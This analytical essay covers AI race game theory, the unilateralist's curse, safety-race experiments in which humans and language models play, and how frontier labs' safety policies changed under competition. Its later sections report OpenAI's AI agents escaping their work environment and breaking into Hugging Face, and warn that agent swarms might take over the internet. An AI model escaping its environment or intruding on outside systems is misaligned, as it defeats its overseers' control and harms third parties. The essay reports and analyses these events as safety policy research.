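Whether deployment is worth doing at all is a separate matter. For that, the leader's payoff must be above zero, and *D* counts in full:

positive-value threshold = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

If *I* = 10, *D* = 100, *π* = 0.8 and the follower gets no share, the pre-emption threshold is 10/0.8 = 12.5 and the positive-value threshold is 30/0.8 = 37.5. When *V* reaches 20, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20. A developer therefore deploys despite the expected loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys instead. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

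With no share for the follower, the band is (1 − *π*)*D*/*π* wide, or 25 in this example. It exists whenever there is any danger at all, and it widens as *D* grows. If *D* doubles to 200, the pre-emption threshold stays at 12.5 while the positive-value threshold rises to 62.5. If the follower does get a share below one half, the band exists only when *D* is greater than *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)). (Tan prints a different condition, which still contains *V* and so can't come from comparing the two thresholds. When *S* is zero, it is the condition for deployment to lose money at a given *V*.)

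In theory, fear of nuclear war worked differently. A country that didn't strike first could expect to survive, so waiting was worth about zero, and a more destructive war made a first strike less attractive. In Tan's AGI race, waiting protects nobody, because the rival deploys anyway and may cause the same disaster. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies this reasoning to Washington and Beijing, and concludes that both would deploy a system they knew was unsafe even if the chance of catastrophe were high. With *π* at one half and the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds are 20 and 120.

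A planner who added up both developers' gains and losses would count the disaster twice and wait until *V* reached 62.5. That total still leaves out everyone else.

### The saviour premium

Now suppose the developer still gives its own AGI a 0.8 chance of being safe but gives its rival's only 0.7. The disaster terms no longer cancel, because the developer thinks a disaster is likelier if the rival goes first. With no share for the follower, the advantage of leading is

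own *π* × *V* − *I* + *D* × (own *π* − rival's *π*)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Here it is 100 × 0.1, or 10, which equals the investment, so the pre-emption threshold falls from 12.5 to zero. The developer would deploy an AGI with no commercial value just to stop its rival from deploying a worse one. The positive-value threshold is still 37.5, so deployment is no more worthwhile in itself.

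In this case, a bigger potential disaster makes the developer deploy sooner. If *D* were 1,000, believing oneself one percentage point safer would be enough to bring the threshold to zero. Tan concludes that the people who most fear AI have the strongest incentive to race if they also distrust their rivals, which is troubling because so many AI companies were founded on both beliefs.

Many people hope that a "warning shot", a frightening accident that humanity survives, would make the industry more cautious. Tan thinks it would do little unless it led governments to change the payoffs, because it would mainly raise people's estimates of *D*, which speeds up deployment when there is a saviour premium. But an accident would probably also change what developers think of their own precautions. If the developer in our example now put both itself and its rival at 0.5, the premium would vanish and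 the pre-emption threshold would rise from zero to 20. An accident at the rival's company might have the opposite effect, by confirming that the rival was the dangerous one.

### Two rivals who each think they are safer

The rival can reason the same way. If each developer puts itself at 0.8 and the other at 0.7, each will have a threshold of zero, though at most one can be right about which is safer. If both are really at 0.75, the true premium is zero and they should wait until *V* reaches at least 13.3, even on Tan's grim logic.

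Tan gives Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of leaders who justify going faster on the grounds that they are more competent at safety than others. ABC News reported that when Musk and Altman faced each other in court, each side accused the other of seeking control. Axios concluded from the testimony that AI leaders can't easily present themselves as more principled than their rivals.

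Two developers who each believe they are the safest could both be right if they feared different things. One may be less likely to lose control of its AI, and the other less likely to use its AI to seize power. But then they disagree about what counts as a disaster, and the model doesn't describe them very well because it has only one *D*.

A premium can also reflect a real gap rather than vanity. Tan suggests that developers who invest different amounts in safety research will end up with different values of *π*. Suppose our developer really is at 0.8 and its rival at 0.7. If one of them is about to deploy, it is better for everyone that the safer one does, because the expected loss from disaster is then 20 for each developer instead of 30.

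Acting on the premium by deploying early reduces it, because the developer spends less time on safety research. Tan assumes that *π* grows with the time *τ* spent on this research, as *π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the speed at which researchers learn. If *λ* is 0.2 a year, eight years of research give a *π* of 0.80, seven give 0.75 and six give 0.70. A developer that deploys after six years instead of eight to forestall a rival at 0.70 is then exactly as dangerous as that rival. Tan's calculation of the premium leaves out this effect because it holds each developer's *π* fixed.

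The belief can also be self-fulfilling. When one developer hurries, the other sees it taking fewer precautions and reasonably lowers its estimate of the first one's *π*. This raises the second developer's own premium, so it hurries too, which gives the first better grounds for its initial distrust. Two equally careful companies could escalate far in this way even if neither misread the evidence after the first step.

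### If the rival might wait

Tan's follower always faces a rival that deploys immediately. This assumption does most of the work in the model, and it is easy to relax. Say that if our developer holds back, the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that otherwise nobody deploys and nothing happens, which is worth zero. With the developer at 0.8 and its rival at 0.7, and with *I* still at 10, the pre-emption thresholds are these:

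| Chance that the rival deploys | Threshold if *D* = 100 | Threshold if *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | below 0 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 18.75 | 25 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 62.5 |

When the rival is certain to stay out, the developer has no rival deployment to pre-empt, so the pre-emption threshold equals the positive-value threshold. A worse disaster (a larger *D*) makes the developer deploy sooner if the chance that the rival deploys is above two-thirds, and wait longer, as one would expect, if the chance is lower. A founder who says that the danger is a reason to hurry is therefore also claiming that the rival is quite likely to deploy soon.

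Abraham and colleagues avoid the cancellation in much the same way. In their model, countries pay the shared cost *c* only if at least one of them accelerates, so restraint by both countries actually prevents something. Let *A* be the payoff of the country that reaches AGI first, *B* the payoff of the other, and *x* the chance that a restrained country wins against an accelerating one. Both countries showing restraint is an equilibrium if

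(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

If *x* is 0.3 and being first is worth 100 more than being second, any shared loss above 20 is enough. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, while he describes its final stage, when the rival is already accelerating. The distinction is fair, but it means his result applies to today's developers only if they are already in the final stage or will reach it without stopping first.

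If developers can wait, the suicide region becomes the same coordination game, and Tan's race is its bad equilibrium. In the earlier example, with *V* at 20 and both developers at 0.8, each gets zero if neither deploys. If only one deploys, it gets −14 and the other gets −20.

A philosophy teacher makes this case at length in the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If nobody building AGI is a real option, a pause can hold once the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad disaster would be. The cutoff is 10% for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the cutoff, though it does affect how much a developer must trust its rival before it is willing to wait. Yet people usually cite fear of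 losing as the reason a pause is impossible. One commenter objected that the people in charge might value winning far more than the post assumes, because superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

Tan thinks reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to race early on, because a developer that could see its rival was years from deploying would have no reason to pre-empt it. Near the end, he expects monitoring to increase that pressure, because a developer that is behind may rush out whatever it has when it sees its rival about to finish.

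### How much depends on winner-takes-all

Tan assumes that the follower gets practically nothing, and his pre-emption threshold is very sensitive to this assumption. In the example with equal beliefs, giving the follower a quarter of the value raises the thresholds from 12.5 and 37.5 to 25 and 50. At a share of 40%, both thresholds are 62.5, the same as the planner's, and the suicide region disappears. At 50%, nobody gains by going first. Tan therefore favours "windfall clauses", which require the winner to share the proceeds.

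Several companies share the AI market today, so the idea that a follower would get no share is a prediction about AGI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the winner's advantage vary in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Each state pauses out of self-interest if the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe has to be for a state to pause. But two evenly matched states are still likely to race unless they fear catastrophe a great deal. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, but the paper's result depends on how bad catastrophe would be, and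 they don't claim that states will always pause.

Sharing the prize does not reduce the saviour premium, however, because the developer's reason for going first was never money. In the example with unequal beliefs, the pre-emption threshold is still zero when the follower gets 40% of the value, or even 50%.

Tan's other remedy works better on such a developer. The developer would have to post a large sum before deploying, and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. When beliefs are equal, a liability of 2*D*, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, raises the threshold from 12.5 to the planner's 62.5. With a saviour premium of 10, the threshold still rises from zero to 50. Tan admits that no company could put up that much, though he thinks smaller sums would help. In his equation, a developer expects to pay in proportion to its own estimate of the danger, so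 the liability would barely deter one that wrongly thinks its AGI is almost perfectly safe. Taking the money from any developer that deploys without a certificate, as his text proposes, avoids this problem because the penalty doesn't depend on the developer's own estimate.

### The unilateralist's curse

Tan describes the saviour premium as a version of the "unilateralist's curse", but the curse can arise without a rival or a high opinion of oneself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It occurs when people who all want the common good can each do something alone that affects everyone, and each decides by their own judgment. The act then happens if even one person thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

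Suppose the act's true value is −1, so nobody should do it. Each party estimates that value with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single party will wrongly think the act beneficial 16% of the time. If five parties judge independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With ten parties, it is 82%. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased.

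Auctions have the same problem. The highest bidder is usually the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth, which economists call the winner's curse.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that closely resembles the founders' argument. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He thought this a threat to mankind and vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have done the same. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. By this account, he set off Britain's atomic bomb project by himself. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

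### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the parties to share what they know before anyone acts. But this takes time, they may not know who the others are, and the information itself is sometimes dangerous. People also keep disagreeing after they have heard the same arguments.

A party that can't talk to the others can still correct for the curse by asking what the act is probably worth given that everyone else considered it and decided against it, much as a sensible bidder bids less than the item seems to be worth. Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this requires when the true values of possible acts vary around zero as widely as the parties' errors in estimating them. If there are two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. Four parties who followed this rule would carry out the harmful act in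 the example 9% of the time instead of 50%. The extra caution would rarely stop them from carrying out an act worth +1, which they would still do about 94% of the time.

Few people can do such calculations about real decisions, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose that people leave the decision to the group and keep their opinions. They should "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow an existing law, or it could vote. A person who can't arrange a vote could try to guess how it would have gone. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, although nobody would accept it. For five parties and an act worth −1, the rules compare as follows:

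| How the five decide | How often they do the harmful act |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% |
| One member decides for all | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% |

Scientists have managed something like this before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

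The obvious objection is that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and concede that their principle might not have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, so the curse could have pushed them closer to the right amount of boldness. I find that persuasive about medieval scholars, but much less so about a technology whose failures might leave nobody alive to remember them.

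Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society often manages the curse without anyone thinking about it. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the harmful ones. Entrepreneurs usually overrate their ideas, but the economy benefits from their trying anyway. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, as with rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He says future AI falls into all three categories.

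### Whether founding an AI company fits

The unilateralist's curse fits the decision to start a frontier AI developer well in some ways. A founder needs no permission from other researchers or the public, and the effects of the decision are very hard to estimate. Many capable people must have considered starting such a company and decided that it would do more harm than good. Nobody hears about them, while the few who reached the opposite conclusion now run companies. A founder who noticed this should treat the others' restraint as evidence and require a larger expected benefit before going ahead.

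The model leaves out what founders stand to gain. If money and ambition raise each party's estimate by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of five does the harmful act rises from 58% to 84%. Needing investors and staff restrains founders less than it should, because a founder can keep asking until somebody says yes, so funding too depends on the most optimistic investors.

The model assumes that the act has the same value whoever does it. This fits less well here, because founders start companies believing that it matters who does it. A careful founder could be right to go ahead where a careless one would be wrong, and shouldn't necessarily defer to people who were judging their own prospects rather than the founder's. The curse then applies instead to founders' estimates of how much safer their own company would be, and the people who overestimate this are the most likely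 to start one.

Founding a company also differs from the model in that one founding doesn't decide the outcome for everyone. Once one person publishes the design of a bomb, it no longer matters that others kept it secret. A sixth frontier developer joins a race that five others have already started, so it can't create the whole danger by entering or prevent it by staying out. The decision to deploy the first AGI is much closer to the model, because any one of the developers could make it for everybody.

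The formula also assumes that founders' errors are independent, which is doubtful because AI founders have often worked together and read the same forecasts. If they share a mistake, adding more founders increases the danger less than the formula implies, but a vote among them wouldn't correct the mistake.

The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone to take part. Suppose a joint slowdown would be worth +1 and needs all five developers. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses, even if all five want only what is best for the world.

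Whether a majority vote would solve this problem depends on who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly imagine a vote among those able to do the act, and they admit that this could skew the result, since some people never acquired the ability only because they thought the act wrong. A vote among today's frontier developers would leave out Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and everyone who stayed away because they thought AGI too dangerous to build.

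## What competitive pressure has done to safety work

If the models of the race are right, rivals take risks that they would avoid without competition. Experiments can test part of this under known rules, but with small stakes. Companies' own records show what happened when the stakes were real, but competition is only one of many possible causes.

### A race between strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. Each round also pays each player 1 unit if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player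 gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The loser never suffers a setback.

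In a race of exactly nine rounds, a player can expect to earn these amounts:

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe just once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair that always chooses Unsafe does much worse than a pair that always chooses Safe. But a single Unsafe choice beats a rival who never makes one, and it adds at most ten percentage points of risk. So the temptation to cheat a little is strong in all three groups.

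Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which they added after seeing the first results, took more risks than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. They had also expected people who liked risky gambles to choose Unsafe more often, but those people did not.

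They then searched the data for other patterns. In the clearest one, when a player had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move someone from 50% to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (*p* = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern reversed, and those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. When Fernández Domingos and Han averaged over all these situations,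 being ahead or behind had no clear effect.

One problem is that choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead, so the leaders include many of the players most inclined to choose it. This could hide a real fear of falling behind, but the experiment does not show that laggards cut corners. The evidence that people copy a risky rival is better, although it is also only a correlation because the rival's choices were not assigned at random.

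The two researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. With their main settings, it predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels, which is very different from what people chose. They made the model resemble the data by greatly reducing the effect of payoffs on which strategies spread. People seem to have responded to the size of the risk far less than a theorist would expect.

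### The same race with language models

Both researchers also worked on a version of the game for AI players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play it, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the people in the first experiment. Six of the seven did as follows:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of its next choice |
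|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Its position, though weakly |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | The rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | The maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | The maximum risk |

People differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues used a computer to group races with similar sequences of moves, and found eleven groups. Human players appeared in all of them, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it didn't play like a typical person, and more than half of its races fitted none of the groups.

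The models also reacted to risk in ways that people didn't. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the maximum risk was high. As the table of earnings above shows, this is close to what a pair of players would choose if they could agree to act alike. Playing against itself may have helped the model choose this way.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led, which looks like fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe more than 80% of the time in every position without such a description, and less than 4% of the time in every position when the prompt described a cautious executive. Across the models tested this way, changing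 the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, risk tolerance, as measured, made no detectable difference.

Language models may not always understand the game they are playing. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model than the seven they compared. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They didn't give this test to the seven models, which may well do better. Still, a researcher who used language models as substitutes for executives would learn much more about the effects of the prompt's wording than about executives.

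### From the game to a company

Neither experiment shows that competition makes people take more risks, because neither included a comparison group that developed the technology without a rival. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, so some players may have made them for the money rather than to win the race.

The danger in the game also differs from the one that worries AI developers, because a setback hurts only the winner. A careful player who loses the race is safe, whereas in most of the theoretical models an AI disaster hurts everyone. A version of the game in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would test those models much better.

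The players competed for £2, knew the exact odds and couldn't talk to each other. Executives have billions of dollars at stake and don't know the odds, but they can negotiate, and they answer to regulators, boards and employees who might quit. The habit of matching a rival probably still carries over, since executives are people too and the players did it even where it was expensive. If so, visible carelessness or care at one company could spread to others.

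### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe dangers and what safeguards they need. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

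The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons. Anyone who wants that help can get it from the rival, so a second such model from OpenAI would add little to the overall risk. OpenAI could then pass its own check just when its safeguards might matter. If every developer had this clause, the others would need to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

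Fortune (2025) reported that the clause about rivals was one of the main targets of criticism. Critics also objected that OpenAI had made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. Competition doesn't explain the whole revision, though. The first reason given in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is that stronger models take more planning and coordination to make safe, and only the clause about rivals gives competition as a reason for doing less. That clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure and wanted permission to respond to it, but it doesn't lower any safeguard by itself, so it doesn't show that OpenAI gave in.

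### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise and eventually withdrew it. In September 2023, it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more capable models and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

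The promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Competition had therefore weakened the written promise well over a year before Anthropic abandoned it.

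On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no general commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting models from theft by a hostile state's hackers, for example, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

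Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
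- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The first commitment no longer applies if Anthropic has even one close rival, and the second no longer applies if even one rival is careless. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay in the most worrying case, a close race with a careless competitor. It may still choose to delay, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Its July 2026 version kept the appendix on competitors.

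The company gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that future models would need. RAND, a research institute, had described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

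Anthropic was blunter about its rivals elsewhere. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

So competition was one of several causes, but much of the others' effect depended on it. A developer with no rivals could wait until it was able to tell whether its model was dangerous and protect it from thieves. Its investors would complain and its chips would still cost money, but it wouldn't fall behind anyone. Anthropic says in the policy that falling behind would make a pause bad for safety, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

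Anthropic wrote in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a choice it expected to face between pausing and keeping up with rivals. A company also has some reason to exaggerate the role of competition, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that it didn't want to lose sales.

The timing gives sceptics some support. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Perhaps Anthropic dropped a rule that was about to become burdensome, or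 one that nobody could apply, or both. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so burdensome.

They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They worried less than others about the lost promise, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the promise had always been conditional. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break. Above all, they value the public list of safety goals that Anthropic offered in exchange, along with regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic might end up explaining in those reports that the risk is too high and that it is going ahead anyway.

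Two of their criticisms help separate competition from other motives. The first is that if the lack of coordination is really the problem, Anthropic should be pushing for strong regulation, and they think it has done less than its own reasoning implies. The second is that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, which would cost relatively little and which its rivals don't prevent it from doing. Competition explains why Anthropic wouldn't promise to stop, but it doesn't explain these omissions nearly as well.

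### A researcher who left

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. He thought both were heading straight for self-improving superintelligence that would be difficult or impossible to control.

Resigning is a sacrifice, so Coxon very likely meant what he said. His post is also evidence that the race felt real to someone inside Anthropic, but it doesn't identify a test that the company skipped or a safeguard that it weakened because of OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, and he believes that Anthropic is trying its best. Since the two men had much the same view of the risk, the resignation is better evidence of how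 Coxon judged his own part in the race than of what the race had done to Anthropic's precautions.

### When companies held back

Developers have also taken on safety work that their rivals had not forced on them. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for its more capable models. They include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic did this as a precaution, unsure whether the models were dangerous enough to need it. Its promise seems to have worked as intended here, because the company had to build good filters before it could comply.

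Anthropic later judged the burden of these safeguards to be reasonable, so they are evidence that a developer in a race will accept some burden for safety, but not that it will accept a large one. In the same month, it had also made the standard somewhat easier to meet by no longer requiring its security measures to withstand sophisticated employees who might steal a model. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't depend much on that kind of theft, which is plausible, and it didn't mention competitors.

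Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 cost it more, since a rival took the work. But that dispute was about how a customer could use its models. Anthropic gave up revenue without slowing its research, which is easier for a developer than stopping training while others continue.

In August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the environment in which they were supposed to work and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Axios, OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. No law required it to, and it had strong competitors at the time. A serious accident can evidently outweigh the fear of falling behind, for a while and for some of the work. But the pause did not keep OpenAI from launching a major model the following month, GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI. Within days of the launch, OpenAI's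 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, was unimpressed by such warnings. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Mandatory audits would also bind OpenAI's competitors, at least those that do business in those states. If only the fear of falling behind kept OpenAI from doing more for safety, it should have welcomed them.

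## Why rivals who favour slowing down find it hard to do so

By mid-September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI companies should slow down. In a coordination game, companies that would all rather slow down only need to trust each other to do it. Yet by December the most concrete result was that Anthropic had postponed one training run by about six weeks.

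### From a letter to a delay

On 28 July, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement. OpenAI's endorsement, which Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

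A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the world might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, might take over the internet within 6–12 months. He thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

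1. Every frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support the same day, and that Altman promised OpenAI would let evaluators in too.

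On 29 September, Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company was to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. The accord does not limit the speed of development and nobody can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argued that every signatory already had all four controls.

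In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days before using each new one in research on making models more capable.

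### The rival that carries on

The July signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The month before, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, had written that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that if Anthropic stopped alone, little would change except the front-runner. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

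At least one competitor, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, had already rejected the calls for a slowdown. He could sign the accord without contradicting himself because it does not limit how fast Meta develops AI.

American executives also worry that Chinese developers would use a slowdown to overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doubts that they could. It estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs so closely, for example by learning from their models and copying methods they have already proved. Following therefore cuts the gap by about half, and the gap would widen again if American labs gave Chinese labs less to follow. If American companies limited their computing power, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it.

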